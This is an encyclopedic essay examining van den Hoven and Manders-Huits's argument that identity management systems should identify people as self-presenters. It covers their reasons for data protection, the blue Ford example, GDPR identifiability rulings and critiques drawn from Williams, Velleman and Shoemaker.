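# Jeroen van den Hoven and Noëmi Manders-Huits on moral identification in identity management

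## Identity management and the existing case for data protection

In the ethics of information technology, moral identification means identifying a person as someone who has a view of themselves and of the labels that others apply to them. The philosophers Noëmi Manders-Huits and Jeroen van den Hoven developed the idea between 2006 and 2010 at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, taking it from a passage by the British philosopher Bernard Williams. They presented it as a requirement for identity management systems, which are software that controls people's access to places and services and stores digital descriptions of them for other uses. The requirement is the last step in a longer argument for restricting what organisations do with data about people. Van den Hoven had worked out much of that argument before the two began writing together.

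### The authors and the three versions

Van den Hoven worked at Erasmus University Rotterdam before becoming professor of moral philosophy at Delft. Manders-Huits studied philosophy and business administration in Rotterdam and wrote a master's thesis on the philosophical semantics of personal data in 2004. She then took her doctorate at Delft under van den Hoven. She has published under the surnames Manders, Manders-Huits and Huits.

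Van den Hoven and Manders first set out the argument in *Identiteitsmanagement en morele identificatie* (2006), an article in a Dutch philosophy journal. Manders-Huits and van den Hoven then wrote an English version, *Moral identification in Identity Management Systems*, for a 2007 conference, adding a running example from Dutch health care. Springer published it in 2008. Huits included a third version, a joint English translation of the Dutch article, as a chapter of her doctoral thesis, *Designing for Moral Identity in Information Technology* (2010). The translation is an imperfect guide to the 2006 wording, since two of its invented examples are dated 2010.

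### What identity management systems do

In the 2000s governments and companies were investing heavily in technology that could establish who someone was at an airport, in a shop or on the internet. Manders-Huits and van den Hoven pointed out that "identity management" covered two jobs. The first is controlling access, which means checking a person's identity, for instance by a password, an identity card or a fingerprint, and admitting them to the buildings, networks or services they are authorised to use. The second is storing detailed descriptions of people, sometimes for purposes nobody has yet thought of. Organisations act on these descriptions, so the way a system describes people affects their rights, their opportunities and the limits that others place on them.

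Van den Hoven and Manders-Huits used the example of a national Electronic Health Record, which Dutch ministries and agencies were building so that caregivers could share patient data. Judging from pilot tests, the authors expected the data to stay decentralised. A service called the National Switch Point would route and authorise each request, and a national identification number, the Citizen Service Number, would link the data to the patient. Patients could view their own records by entering that number with a personal code. The authors admitted that the example did not cover their whole argument, because the system was designed only for health care, while many commercial databases have no fixed purpose.

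The category recorded for a person in a file can have serious consequences. Van den Hoven and Manders-Huits mention the administrative labels "Jew", "Hutu" and "Tutsi", and racial categories such as "coloured" and "honorary white". Rwandan identity cards stated the holder's ethnic group, and during the genocide of 1994 killers at roadblocks used the cards to pick out Tutsi. Insurers and banks also sort people, by postal code, income, education and behaviour. The stakes there are far lower, but in both settings someone acts on a category that the person had no part in choosing. Manders-Huits adds a case in which nobody intended to label anyone. Google put historical maps of Tokyo online that showed where the Burakumin, the lowest caste of feudal Japan, had lived. This let anyone screen out job applicants with links to those districts, and Google took the maps down once the effects became clear.

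Van den Hoven and Manders-Huits did not oppose identity management as such. They granted that governments understandably want to know who evades tax or who is a serial rapist, and also who is worst off and needs help. In *Information Technology, Privacy, and the Protection of Personal Data*, a 2008 chapter in a Cambridge collection, van den Hoven explained the demand for data by asking who collects them and for whose benefit. A government may want to tell citizens about benefits they have not claimed, and a company may want to offer customers things they would like. Companies also protect themselves against customers who do not pay and employees who do not work when out of sight. Governments have to deal with free riders, who, he argued, can enjoy public goods without contributing to them only while they remain anonymous.

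Tax evasion shows why identification matters. Suppose the tax office knows that taxpayer X has more than a million dollars in the bank. X has another half a million in an account under the false name Y. The office cannot add the two sums together until it learns that X and Y are the same person. Van den Hoven concluded that governments and companies would keep collecting personal data and would welcome any technology that helped. He therefore turned to the reasons for limiting what they may do with the data.

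### Arguing without a definition of privacy

Philosophers had not agreed on what privacy is, and in politics, liberals defended an individual right to privacy while communitarians stressed what a community gains from knowing about its members. Van den Hoven thought lawmakers and engineers could not wait for these disputes to end. He proposed asking directly why we should protect personal data, just as we might ask why we should protect nuclear reactors, medieval manuscripts or babies. We have good reasons to restrict access to each of these, but the reasons differ from case to case.

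Van den Hoven had been dividing the question this way for more than a decade. At a conference on health data in Virginia, which van den Hoven and Cushman (1996) described in *Privacy, Health Care Data and Information Technology*, he argued for separating violations of privacy from information-based harm and informational injustice. Four years later he had added a concern with fairness in the market for data. In *Privacy and health information*, van den Hoven (2000) replied to the physician Don Detmer, who held that patients who opt out of sharing their records make it harder to measure and improve the quality of care. Van den Hoven accepted that the communitarian side had a point, and offered reasons for protecting health data that both sides could endorse. The joint paper reuses these reasons, in places almost word for word, and applies them to "identity-related information", which is wider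 than the legal category of "personal data".

### Harm and unfair bargains

Information-based harm is harm that would have been impossible or more difficult to do without data about the victim. Identity thieves empty bank accounts and ruin credit records. Stalkers have used online databases to track people down. To justify restricting access to such data, van den Hoven and Manders-Huits appeal to John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which says that society may coerce people only to prevent harm to others. They compare data with guns, arguing that fewer people will be hurt if fewer people can get hold of them.

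The comparison fills a gap in the argument, because Mill's principle most obviously permits restraining people who threaten harm, whereas a rule that closes a database also restrains the many people who would have used it innocently. Van den Hoven acknowledges this drawback in his own chapter, where he writes that protection reduces both everyone's freedom to know things and the chance that some people will be harmed. He also counts slower harms, such as the damage to a person's career when someone releases selected facts about them bit by bit.

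Van den Hoven's most serious example is the Dutch population register, which the Nazis used during the occupation to find and deport Jews. He thinks it would be strange to say that the Nazis violated their victims' privacy, and better to say that they used insufficiently protected data to take people from their houses and send them to concentration camps. The example supports his wider strategy because we can see what was wrong with using the register this way without any theory of privacy.

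Informational inequality concerns the terms on which people give data away. A shopper who buys coffee also supplies a record of the purchase, which the shop adds to a file and which has its own market value. Loyalty cards, an example in the thesis translation, work this way. Manders-Huits and van den Hoven object to the state of this market, not to the trade itself, and they observe that discounts and convenience have already settled many privacy complaints. Many shoppers do not know that they have something to sell. Those who do often cannot get a fair price, and they may not understand what they agree to when they sign. In his own chapter, van den Hoven adds that shops can combine customer profiles with changing prices to charge some people more than others.

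This reason for data protection is limited because the remedy is a fairer contract. If a customer understands the terms and gets a good price for her medical history, she has no complaint on these grounds, even if the buyer is her employer.

### Walzer's spheres

Informational injustice can explain what is wrong with that sale. The idea comes from *Spheres of Justice* (1983), in which the American political philosopher Michael Walzer argued against John Rawls. Rawls had proposed universal principles for distributing "primary goods", things that people need whatever else they want in life. Walzer replied that no single list of basic goods fits every society, unless the list is too abstract to guide any actual distribution. Goods get their meaning from the people who share them, and one has to know what a good means to them before one can say who should have it. Medical treatment should go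 to those who need it, and money should change hands by free exchange. (On political office the versions differ: the 2008 paper has it go by desert, the solo chapter and the thesis translation by election.)

Walzer worried about what he called dominant goods, which give their owners command over many other goods. If money could buy votes, university degrees and better hospital treatment, people who did well in commerce would also do well in politics, education and medicine. His principle is that nobody should receive a good x merely because they possess some other good y, without regard to the meaning of x. Societies put this into practice through "blocked exchanges", such as a ban on selling votes. Where the blocks hold, they produce what Walzer called complex equality. Some people will still be much richer than others, but their wealth will not decide how they fare in medicine or politics.

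Nagenborg (2009), in *Designing spheres of informational justice*, credits van den Hoven with applying this to information. On van den Hoven's account, information also has a local meaning, and the rules on who may have it should follow that meaning. Many people are content for others to use their medical data to cure disease in themselves, a relative or a stranger. They object when use of the same data deprives them of a job, a mortgage, a social benefit or a political career. The medical record then works like Walzer's money in reverse, turning a disadvantage in health into one at work or at the bank.

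The harm principle could cover most of those cases, since someone loses a job or a loan. The 2008 paper therefore includes a case in which the person benefits. A librarian sees a reader's cholesterol levels in their medical record and recommends a book on low-fat meals. The advice may well be useful, and no one has made an unfair bargain. The authors hold that people would still object, as they would if a doctor questioned a patient because the patient had borrowed a library book about AIDS.

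Walzer's argument explains the objection if one treats access to information as a good in its own right. The rule in medicine is roughly that the people who treat a patient may know the patient's cholesterol values. The librarian knows them without satisfying that rule. Giving good advice does not make this legitimate, just as governing well does not legitimize a bought vote. But the example depends on a claim about what people would mind, and van den Hoven and Manders-Huits give no evidence for it. A reader who was glad of the recommendation would be a problem for their argument. They could reply that the reader had in effect consented, but then consent, rather than the boundary between spheres, would determine whether the librarian's access was acceptable.

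The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum had proposed a similar standard, contextual integrity, which requires information to flow according to the norms of its context. Van den Hoven complained that she had not explained what separates one context from another, which left the idea "practically empty". With his colleagues Wiegel and Lokhorst, he defined the boundary between contexts as a list of statements about what each person may do with which data. For example, a hospital janitor may not print patient records, and a nurse may not change lab tests. A bank that carries out social security work for the government can install software that keeps the social security data from its commercial branches.

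Such a list is precise enough for a programmer to implement, but it does not settle which restrictions belong on it. Van den Hoven accepts that people have to argue for these case by case. To avoid an empty theory, he has adopted one that needs a new moral argument for every hospital and bank, though he would probably consider that better than debating privacy in the abstract.

Turning moral rules into software in this way is an example of value sensitive design, the practice of building moral values into a technology during its design. *Privacy and Information Technology*, a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that van den Hoven co-wrote, quotes a definition by Batya Friedman and colleagues, who ask designers to account for human values "in a principled and comprehensive manner" throughout the design process. Huits wrote her thesis within a Delft research programme that took this approach.

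### The reasons in 2024, and what they leave out

When van den Hoven, Blaauw and colleagues revised the encyclopedia entry in October 2024, they kept harm, inequality and injustice as reasons for protecting personal data. In an earlier version, inequality concerned contracts that individuals could not negotiate or check. It now also covers targeted pricing, the micro-targeting of voters, and nudging, in which policymakers steer people by the way they present choices. Unlike the shopper with the coffee, a voter whom a campaign has profiled may have sold nothing, but it is unfair that the campaign knows so much more than the voter does. The central claim about injustice is still that information may change its meaning when it moves from health care into commerce, and the passage now refers to Walzer and Nissenbaum.

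The existing case for data protection does not cover some complaints. Suppose that a health record is secure, nobody has traded it, and only the patient's doctors read it. It may still show a visit to a general practitioner about an infected piercing, an example from Manders-Huits and van den Hoven, and the patient may no longer identify with the person they were when they got the piercing. Or it may contain a word like "hysterical" or "unstable". Even if no one misuses the file, the patient can object that someone else has defined who they are.

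To account for this objection, van den Hoven and Manders-Huits add moral autonomy, the capacity to shape and revise one's own moral biography without pressure from others' judgments. Van den Hoven concedes that this is more controversial than the rest of his case. Liberals and communitarians can both oppose harm, exploitation and discrimination, but moral autonomy relies on what he calls the "essentially contested liberal self", which wants to decide for itself what to make of its life. A communitarian may reject that picture of a person.

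## Why data that name no one should be protected, 2006 to 2008

Directive 95/46, the EU's data protection law from 1995 until 2018, covered "personal data", defined as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A person was identifiable if someone could identify them directly or indirectly, for instance by an identification number or by facts about their body, finances or social position. Manders-Huits and van den Hoven thought this definition left out much of the information organisations use to sort people. They proposed protecting "identity-related information", which also includes descriptions that nobody has yet connected with a particular person. The difference matters because a company can decide how to treat people who fit a description long before it knows who they are.

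### Descriptions with and without a person in mind

Van den Hoven and Manders-Huits explain the gap with a distinction borrowed from the American philosopher Keith Donnellan. A guest at a party points across the room and talks about "the man sipping his whisky", but the man is drinking iced tea. Nobody over there fits the description, but the guest is still talking about that man, because she has him in mind and uses the words only to pick him out. Donnellan called this the referential use of a description.

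In the attributive use, a speaker means whoever fits the description, with no particular person in mind. Investigators who open a file on "the murderer of Kennedy", another of the paper's examples, use the phrase this way. They add fingerprints, travel records and witness statements about someone they cannot yet name. If a death they were investigating proved accidental, their file on "the murderer" would be about nobody, whereas the guest at the party was still talking about a real man.

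Manders-Huits and van den Hoven read the word "identifiable" in the Directive referentially. On this reading, the law mainly protects descriptions that someone uses to pick out a particular person. It could leave unprotected the large amounts of data that marketing and security departments use attributively.

The Directive probably covered more than they allow, because it included people who could be identified indirectly. One of their examples is the person in seat 55C on a certain flight from Sydney to London. An analyst might use this description with no idea who sat there, which makes the use attributive, but the airline could easily supply the name from its passenger list. Unlike Donnellan's distinction, the legal test does not depend on what the speaker has in mind, only on whether someone could find the person. The Directive's real gap was descriptions that fit several people, or that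 fit one person whom nobody could reasonably trace.

### The blue Ford and the priest

The authors' main example is a file on "the owner of a blue Ford". Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 people in one postal area own a blue Ford. A marketing firm opens a file on the owner, whoever that may be, and adds further descriptions:

| Description added | Owners who still fit |
|---|---|
| Owns a blue Ford and lives in the area | 60 |
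| Always takes the nine o'clock train | 12 |
| Gets off at Central Station | 3 |
| Took 200 euros from a certain cash machine at 14:21 on 1 August | 1 |

Nobody at the firm has learned a name or seen a face. The last fact the firm adds to the file is no more intimate than the others, but with it the file describes only one person, whom the bank could name. If the law protects the file only from that point on, the firm was free to collect everything else in it.

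Manders-Huits and van den Hoven support the example with a story from the Israeli legal scholar Ruth Gavison. A priest at a party says that the first person who ever confessed to him admitted to murder. A few minutes later a man joins the group and says that he was the first person to confess to the priest, so the group can infer that he admitted to murder.

Gavison thought that neither remark violated the man's privacy, since the first was anonymous and the man volunteered the second. Yet the guests now know that he confessed to murder, because his remark linked the anonymous information to him. Gavison told the story while discussing the requirement that a loss of privacy involve information "about" an individual. Manders-Huits and van den Hoven suggest that data protection should reconsider this requirement.

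The priest presumably had a particular man in mind when he spoke, and the guests did not, so his words were referential for him and attributive for them. How anonymous the description was depended on what each listener knew.

Both examples show that anonymous information is risky because someone may later link it to a person. A defender of the Directive could agree and reply that the word "identifiable" was there to deal with this risk. The authors need a further reason to protect descriptions that will never narrow to one person, and there is one in the translation in Huits's thesis, where the morally relevant fact is that organisations use such descriptions to structure their dealings with people. An insurer that raises its premium for owners of blue Fords in one postal area affects all 60 of them, and it can set the price before any of them has asked for a quote.

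### Recognising someone from files alone

The American philosopher John Perry suggested a different reason for a narrow category. His "objective representations" are descriptions, such as a name or an address, whose content does not depend on who made them. He thought people gather information about others, and act on it, through roles such as standing in front of someone or being on the phone with them. Someone who receives a business card connects the printed details with the person handing it over. After they part, the details are no longer attached to a perception of that person. When they meet again, the recipient recognises the person, reattaches the details and can act on them. Perry concluded that a representation that could never be reattached to its source would be "quite useless". If he is right, detached data might seem harmless until someone meets the person the data describe.

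Manders-Huits and van den Hoven reply with the case of an insurance clerk handling a claim for a stolen bicycle. He knows the claimants only as names and file numbers. During his lunch break he realises that the same person had a bicycle stolen last year. He has recognised someone he has never seen. Until then he had two separate files in his head, and what he knew from one did not affect how he read the other. The version in Huits adds that the company can act without meeting the claimant, by sending a letter or an email, or by refusing a service.

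The example of the clerk shows that recognition does not require perception, but it is less effective against Perry's actual claim. Perry spoke of representations with no *possibility* of reattachment, and a letter that reaches the right door arguably reattaches one. The example also does little to show a gap in the law. The clerk works with names, so the claims were ordinary personal data under the Directive, which never required anyone to see the data subject. The authors do establish that an organisation can recognise people and act on their files without any of its staff meeting them.

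### The legal definition since 2008

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the Directive in 2018, kept the core of the old definition. Its Article 4(1) adds examples such as location data and online identifiers (quoted in Korff's 2025 draft handbook for data protection officers). The change that matters most for the blue Ford is in Recital 26 of the preamble. Under that recital, deciding whether a person is identifiable involves considering all the means that the data holder or someone else is reasonably likely to use, "such as singling out" (DSGVO-Portal, *GDPR Recital 26*).

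The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, explained the test in a consultation draft of July 2026, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*. Under the draft, a person is identifiable if someone can distinguish them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently, even without a name. The blue Ford file would therefore become personal data once it singled out one owner, provided the firm had realistic means of doing so. A description that fits 60 people distinguishes none of them, so on its own it would normally remain outside the law.

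Under the same draft, data can be anonymous for one holder and personal for another. The EDPB cites a case in which the EU Court of Justice had to decide whether a press release contained personal data. Since the release was meant for journalists, the Court considered what an investigative journalist could find out, not only what an average reader could. Gavison's priest would also have had to consider his listeners, because his remark was safe only among guests who would never meet the man.

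The Court returned to the question in *EDPS v SRB*, decided on 4 September 2025. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency, invited the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It passed some of the comments to the auditing firm Deloitte in pseudonymised form, meaning they could be linked to their authors only with additional information. Some authors complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees EU institutions, that nobody had told them about Deloitte.

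The Court of Justice of the EU summarised three findings in *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025). Personal opinions necessarily relate to the people who express them. Pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone, because a recipient may be unable to identify anyone. But the SRB's duty to inform people depended on whether the SRB could identify them when it collected the comments, so it made no difference whether Deloitte could. The Court sent the case back to the lower court, according to its notice *Case C-413/23 P* (2025).

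The Court's finding on pseudonymised data conflicts with Van den Hoven and Manders-Huits's proposal. They would protect a description even when it is held by someone who cannot tell whom it describes, but the Court accepted that such a holder may have no personal data.

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing this approach into the GDPR's definition of personal data, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The lawyer Ulrich Baumgartner, writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quoted the three sentences it wanted to add. Information would not be personal for everyone merely because someone could identify the person. It would not be personal for an organisation that had no reasonably likely means of identifying them. It would also not become personal for that organisation merely because a later recipient might have such means. Baumgartner welcomed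 the proposal and argued that only the sentence about later recipients would change the law. Under that sentence, the marketing firm could pass its file to a bank that could name the owner, and the file would still not be personal data in the firm's own hands.

In February 2026 the EDPB and EDPS (2026) urged lawmakers to reject the change, warning that it would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data". The member states also resisted, and the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) replaced the Commission's reasoning with a plan for EDPB guidelines on when a person is identifiable. The governments settled their negotiating position on 21 October, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, this position keeps the existing definition, although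 The Brussels Times, in *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026), reported that it adds wording on pseudonymisation and on when someone is identifiable. In late October the European Parliament had not yet agreed its own position, so negotiations could not begin and the old definition remained in force.

### How far the wider category reaches

Some critics think the existing definition covers too much. The policy blog Truth on the Market, in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), accused regulators of interpreting the GDPR into a "law of everything". The complaint would apply more strongly to identity-related information. Manders-Huits and van den Hoven want to protect whatever can help someone learn more about people, and almost any fact might do that, including the number of blue Fords sold last year.

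Van den Hoven and Manders-Huits do not say where the category stops, but current EU law suggests one possible limit. According to the EDPB, information relates to a person through its content, its purpose or its effect. Information about a car can relate to the owner if someone is likely to use it to evaluate the owner or influence their behaviour. Van den Hoven and Manders-Huits could require that information relate to a person in this way, but drop the further requirement that the person be identifiable. A count of blue Fords would then need no protection when a council used it to plan a road, but would need it when an insurer used it to set premiums. This fits their concern with how organisations deal with people. But nobody could tell from a file alone whether it was protected, and the council might sell its count to the insurer.

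### Consent when nobody knows whom to ask

Manders-Huits and van den Hoven conclude that access to all identity-related information should depend on the informed consent of "the person in question". In the blue Ford example, there is no such person until the last entry. The firm could ask all 60 owners, but it would first have to find out who they were, which would create the kind of file the rule is supposed to restrict. It would also need to know what to do if 59 agreed and one refused. Manders-Huits and van den Hoven also note that the police have considerable freedom in filling files on suspects, and consent cannot be required for every such file because a murderer is unlikely to give it.

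An organisation can sometimes solve the problem by asking people for consent while it still knows who they are. Much anonymous data starts out linked to a known person, as the comments sent to Deloitte did, and a bank could ask its customers before releasing records of their withdrawals. This would not help with a street camera that films every passing Ford. A customer who agreed also could not foresee which later fact would make the record identify them.

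Other safeguards do not need anyone's permission. In a separate chapter of her thesis, Huits proposes a "principle of minimalism", under which designers of government systems keep information to a minimum. She was worried about "accumulative informational harm", which arises when many seemingly innocuous pieces of information add up, and whose victims and perpetrators are hard to identify. The blue Ford file fits this description well. Lawmakers could also ban particular uses outright, based on the harm and injustice the authors had already described.

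Asking for consent was meant to give car owners a say. Minimal data collection and outright bans protect them but don't do this. A duty to explain would come closer to giving them a say. An insurer that charges more for blue Fords in one area could be required to tell each applicant so before selling a policy. The applicant could then dispute the description or how the insurer uses it, and the insurer would not have to trace all 60 owners.

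## The argument for moral identification, 2006 to 2010

If an insurer has to explain its prices, its customers get some say in how it describes them. Manders-Huits and van den Hoven argue that organisations owe people a say of this kind even when a description is accurate, secure and costs them nothing. Their reason is moral autonomy. They draw on half a dozen philosophers in a few pages and do not set the argument out in steps, but it runs roughly as follows:

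1. Moral autonomy includes the ability to revise who one is, and people need some freedom from others' judgments to do this.
2. When others fix a description of a person and act on it, they reduce that freedom.
3. People have a basic interest in others recognising them as self-presenters, who choose how to appear.
4. Outsiders know a person only by description. The person also knows their own aims, feelings and attitudes to what they have done.
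5. A person is never finished, so no description stays adequate.
6. Respecting people means making an effort to see the labels applied to them from their point of view.
7. Therefore, anyone who manages other people's identities should be modest in claiming to know them, should identify them as people with a view of themselves, and should let them authorise and correct what others write about them where this is appropriate.

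### Room to revise oneself

Mill defended "experiments in living" because he thought people discover how to live partly by trying things out. Manders-Huits and van den Hoven think other people's judgments can interfere with these experiments. Information about a man called Bill, whether accurate or not, makes it easier to judge him. If Bill learns of a judgment, or only suspects or fears one, he may see himself differently and change his behavior. An employer who searches online for a job applicant's old videos and chat messages may judge the applicant by experiments that ended years ago.

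Huits gives the example of a retired mathematics professor who rereads the love poems he wrote at 17, smiles, and cannot relate to the feelings in them. An administrative system must treat the 17-year-old and the professor as the same person to keep track of his rights and duties. If records A and B belong to the same person, and records B and C do too, then A and C must also belong to the same person. The professor's own sense of who he is does not work this way, because he resembles his earlier selves to different degrees and no longer identifies with some of them.

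It is less clear that other people's judgments hinder such changes. A diagnosis of depression may allow someone to change, and so can criticism from friends. Huits accepts much of this in another chapter of her thesis, where she follows the sociologist George Herbert Mead in holding that people come to experience themselves as selves only within a community. She also cites the French philosopher Paul Ricoeur, who thought people need descriptions from others to develop variations of themselves. The second premise is therefore too strong if it covers every judgment. It is more plausible for stored judgments that outlast the situation they were about and reach people who were not there. A friend who once called Bill unstable can change her mind, but a database entry describing him that way stays the same until someone edits it.

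### Self-presentation and its limits

The third premise comes from the American philosopher David Velleman's account of shame. Velleman argued that shame is anxiety about losing one's standing as someone who can present themselves at all, and not, as is usually thought, a response to others thinking badly of one. When something private shows, a person has failed to manage their public image, and others may doubt their competence as a social agent. He extended this account to stereotypes. A man whom others characterise by his ethnicity may feel shame even if he is not ashamed of his ethnicity, because the stereotype "leaves no room for self-presentation", as Manders-Huits and van den Hoven quote him.

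The authors infer that interfering with someone's self-presentation can damage that person's status as a social agent. In their 2007 draft, they write that Velleman's analysis "shows" this, but in the published paper they write only that it "suggests" it. The weaker verb is better, because Velleman explained the feeling of shame, and a person who does not know that a file exists feels no shame about it. The authors need the further claim that the interest matters even when nobody notices the damage. An account of shame does not establish that claim, though it is plausible, since a person can lose standing without knowing it.

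Self-presentation can also deceive. In the thesis version, a man leaving the pub with his friends runs into his prospective mother-in-law, to whom he has presumably presented himself differently. The sociologist Erving Goffman called keeping such groups apart "audience segregation". It is harmless enough here, but a tenant who hides a history of unpaid rent also practises it.

Velleman's account contains part of an answer, because the interest in being recognised as a self-presenter is more basic than the interest in any particular image. A landlord who checks the tenant's payment history destroys one image of him, but can still listen when the tenant explains that he missed the payments while in hospital. Huits adds that an identity must be coherent and intelligible to other people before anyone can use it in dealing with them. This requirement excludes some fantasies, but a good liar can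 still present a coherent false identity.

People cannot change some facts about themselves by presenting themselves differently. Manders-Huits and van den Hoven mention Rip Van Winkle, who sleeps through the American Revolution and wakes to declare his loyalty to the British king, sincerely but unaware that he is now an American citizen. The thesis version gives dates of birth as an example of facts that have to be standardised. Manders-Huits and van den Hoven quote the philosopher Eugene Garver, who observed that people rarely choose their nationality, sex or religion but "do choose to make these data part of our identity". Van Winkle can decide how much being American will matter to him, but a register of citizens does not need to record that decision.

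The authors therefore say that where people cannot write their biographies "from cover to cover", they should write the suitable parts and have a chance to authorise the rest. In the introduction to her thesis, Huits denies that her view gives individuals "an absolute right" to be sole authors of their administrative identities, and says she wants to reconcile it with the demands of their society. This answers the objection that moral autonomy would let tax evaders edit their own tax files. It also means the principle does not determine who writes which part.

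### What a file leaves out

Huits distinguishes knowing a fact about someone from knowing it about oneself. In an example that draws on Perry's work, Barack Obama can say "Barack Obama lives in Washington" or "I live in Washington". Anyone can know that the first sentence is true, but only Obama can know the fact in the way the second expresses it. Manders-Huits and van den Hoven make the related point that outsiders know a person by description, while the person is also acquainted with the thoughts, emotions and hopes that go with the facts.

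This does not show that people know themselves better than others do, since a doctor may recognise a patient's alcoholism years before the patient admits to it. Van den Hoven and Manders-Huits need only the weaker claim that a file leaves out something relevant, and they draw on the American philosopher Richard Moran to support it. Suppose two men have each struck a colleague, and one is ashamed of it while the other is proud. Their files could be identical, but we would rightly judge the men differently. Moran held that someone's attitude to what they have done is a new fact about them, and that ignoring it means failing to respect the "total evidence". On this view, an official who relies on the file alone is epistemically irresponsible as well as disrespectful.

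Manders-Huits and van den Hoven take Moran's point as a lesson in what they call epistemic modesty. They say it is "impossible to really know other persons as they know and experience themselves", so organisations should not act as though they did. Moran's point could easily support a conclusion they do not want, that an organisation has a reason to collect evidence of shame and pride if these help it judge people fairly. Epistemic modesty limits what one may conclude from a file, and is compatible with keeping the file short.

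The premise that people are unfinished comes from Gabriel Marcel, a French existentialist. He thought a person's motto was not *sum* ("I am") but *sursum* ("upwards"), and denied that a person could be "a statistical element". The authors add a similar phrase from the British philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who described the wish not to be a mere "statistical unit" without purposes of one's own. Berlin was writing about the desire for recognition, which he distinguished from the desire for liberty, so his remark supports what the authors say about recognition better than what they say about autonomy.

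The authors take Marcel's idea far enough to affect their own proposal. They say that a person cannot be identified with anything "limited, definite and unchanging", even in Williams's sense. Even a perfectly sympathetic portrait would then fail once it became permanent. If so, a richer record would not solve the problem, and it matters more that people can reopen the existing one.

### What Williams meant

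The phrase "an effort at identification" comes from Williams's 1962 essay "The Idea of Equality", reprinted in his *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005). Williams wanted to find a sense in which all people are equal. They are not equal in strength or intelligence, and saying that they are equally human seems trivial. He looked for a better answer in the idea of respect.

One of Williams's examples is a man who has spent his life trying to build a machine that could not work. A historian of technology can write him off as a failed inventor. From what Williams called the human point of view, he is a man who *wanted* to be a successful inventor, and his years of effort matter. Williams made the same point about job titles. Someone with the technical attitude sees only a junior executive, while someone taking the human approach sees a person who has that title willingly or unwillingly, perhaps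 with pride or for lack of an alternative. Williams thought we owe everyone an effort to see the world, including the label, from their point of view.

Williams described one person's attitude to another, but Manders-Huits and van den Hoven apply the idea to databases, where one person designs the form, a second fills it in, and a third acts on it years later, possibly without any of them having met the person it describes. Some procedure therefore has to replace the effort at identification. A junior executive knows his title and can be proud of it, whereas people often do not know what categories a system has put them in, and cannot have a point of view on those categories until someone tells them.

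Williams also left people's titles unchanged. His inventor remains a failure in the history of technology, and Williams saw no inconsistency in wanting a hierarchical society whose ranks understood one another as human beings. (He thought such a society would not survive once people began to reflect on how it had shaped their view of their own roles.) The effort at identification therefore gives nobody a right to correct a label. Manders-Huits and van den Hoven base that right on moral autonomy instead.

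Van den Hoven and Manders-Huits leave out a warning that Williams gives soon after the passage they quote. Severely exploited people may come to see themselves exactly as their exploiters see them. Looking at the label from their point of view would then reveal nothing wrong. Williams concludes that respect also forbids suppressing or destroying people's awareness of themselves. This matters for any system that relies on data subjects to challenge how they are labelled, because a patient whom doctors have called hysterical for twenty years may agree with them.

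### Recognition, understanding and endorsement

The texts describe moral identification in three ways that are easy to confuse. In the abstract of the 2008 paper, it means identifying a person as someone "who engages in self-identification". Later in the paper, it requires knowing how things look to the data subject and caring about how that person experiences their own life. The thesis version weakens the knowledge requirement by adding "or at least recognition", but it also requires, as the English paper does not, that a person be identified so that he or she "can (re-)identify with the constructed identity". The three senses can be called recognition, understanding and endorsement.

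Suppose a psychiatrist writes "unstable" in the file of a woman who has come to a clinic in distress. Recognition requires the clinic to treat her as someone with her own view of the entry, so it should tell her about it and let her respond, but it need not find out what her view is. Understanding requires the psychiatrist to ask her, and perhaps to learn that her brother died a week earlier. Endorsement concerns whether she can accept the words as a description of herself, and she might be able to accept "acute grief" but not "unstable".

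An organisation can meet any one of these demands without meeting the others. The clinic could notify its patients of every entry and never read their replies. A marketing firm could study a customer's diary until it understood her point of view, then use what it learned to sell her things without giving her any say. A dating site could describe all its members as charming, and most would endorse the description.

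Understanding is the most intrusive of the three. The woman's grief and how she felt about it may be more private than the word "unstable", and once they are in the file, a later reader can misuse them too. Van den Hoven and Manders-Huits reply in the thesis version that an identity need not be complete. A tax authority does not have to add medical details to do justice to a taxpayer, and whoever holds identity-related information must protect it and use it with restraint. This reply works for the tax authority, which can decide most cases without knowing how anyone feels, but less well for a psychiatrist, who cannot reach a good judgment without asking. The psychiatrist could write down little of what she hears, but then the next doctor would see the label without the explanation.

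A different difficulty with endorsement is that some accurate descriptions are unwelcome. A man with a conviction for fraud may never be happy to see it on file. The word "can" helps here, because he can acknowledge the conviction as part of his life without liking it. To endorse "fraudster" as a permanent description of his character, however, he would have to accept that he will not change. On this interpretation, endorsement tests how a description is worded and does not give the person described a veto. Williams's warning still applies, since people can endorse descriptions that degrade them.

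Recognition fits the argument best because it follows fairly directly from Velleman's premise and does not require the complete understanding that the authors think is impossible. It is also the least demanding requirement, so a clinic that only sends notices could claim to have met it.

### Shoemaker's alternative

The American philosopher David Shoemaker, who later sat on Huits's doctoral committee, offered a related account of privacy in 2010. Conway (2010) quotes him in teaching slides as holding that people have information privacy when they control access to, and the presentation of, unrevealed information about their "self-identity". He counted the properties that stably ground a person's self-directed emotions, such as pride and shame, as part of self-identity.

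Shoemaker's account protects less than Manders-Huits and van den Hoven want to protect. It would normally exclude a patient's blood group, but would cover a diagnosis of depression if her self-esteem depended on it. An organisation would have trouble applying the test, because it would first have to know what each person was proud or ashamed of. But the account explains why some entries matter much more than others, which the broad category of identity-related information does not. Shoemaker also held that the interest grounds a right only when it is strong enough, and the Delft argument has no such threshold.

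The two accounts are more similar on data mining. Shoemaker objected to people piecing together a picture of someone's self-identity without authorisation. According to Conway's summary, the picture may be false, true and shameful, or even true and flattering. In each case the person has lost the ability to manage how others see them. For example, an anonymous hospital donor would have grounds for complaint if a newspaper worked out who she was, even if the story only reflected well on her.

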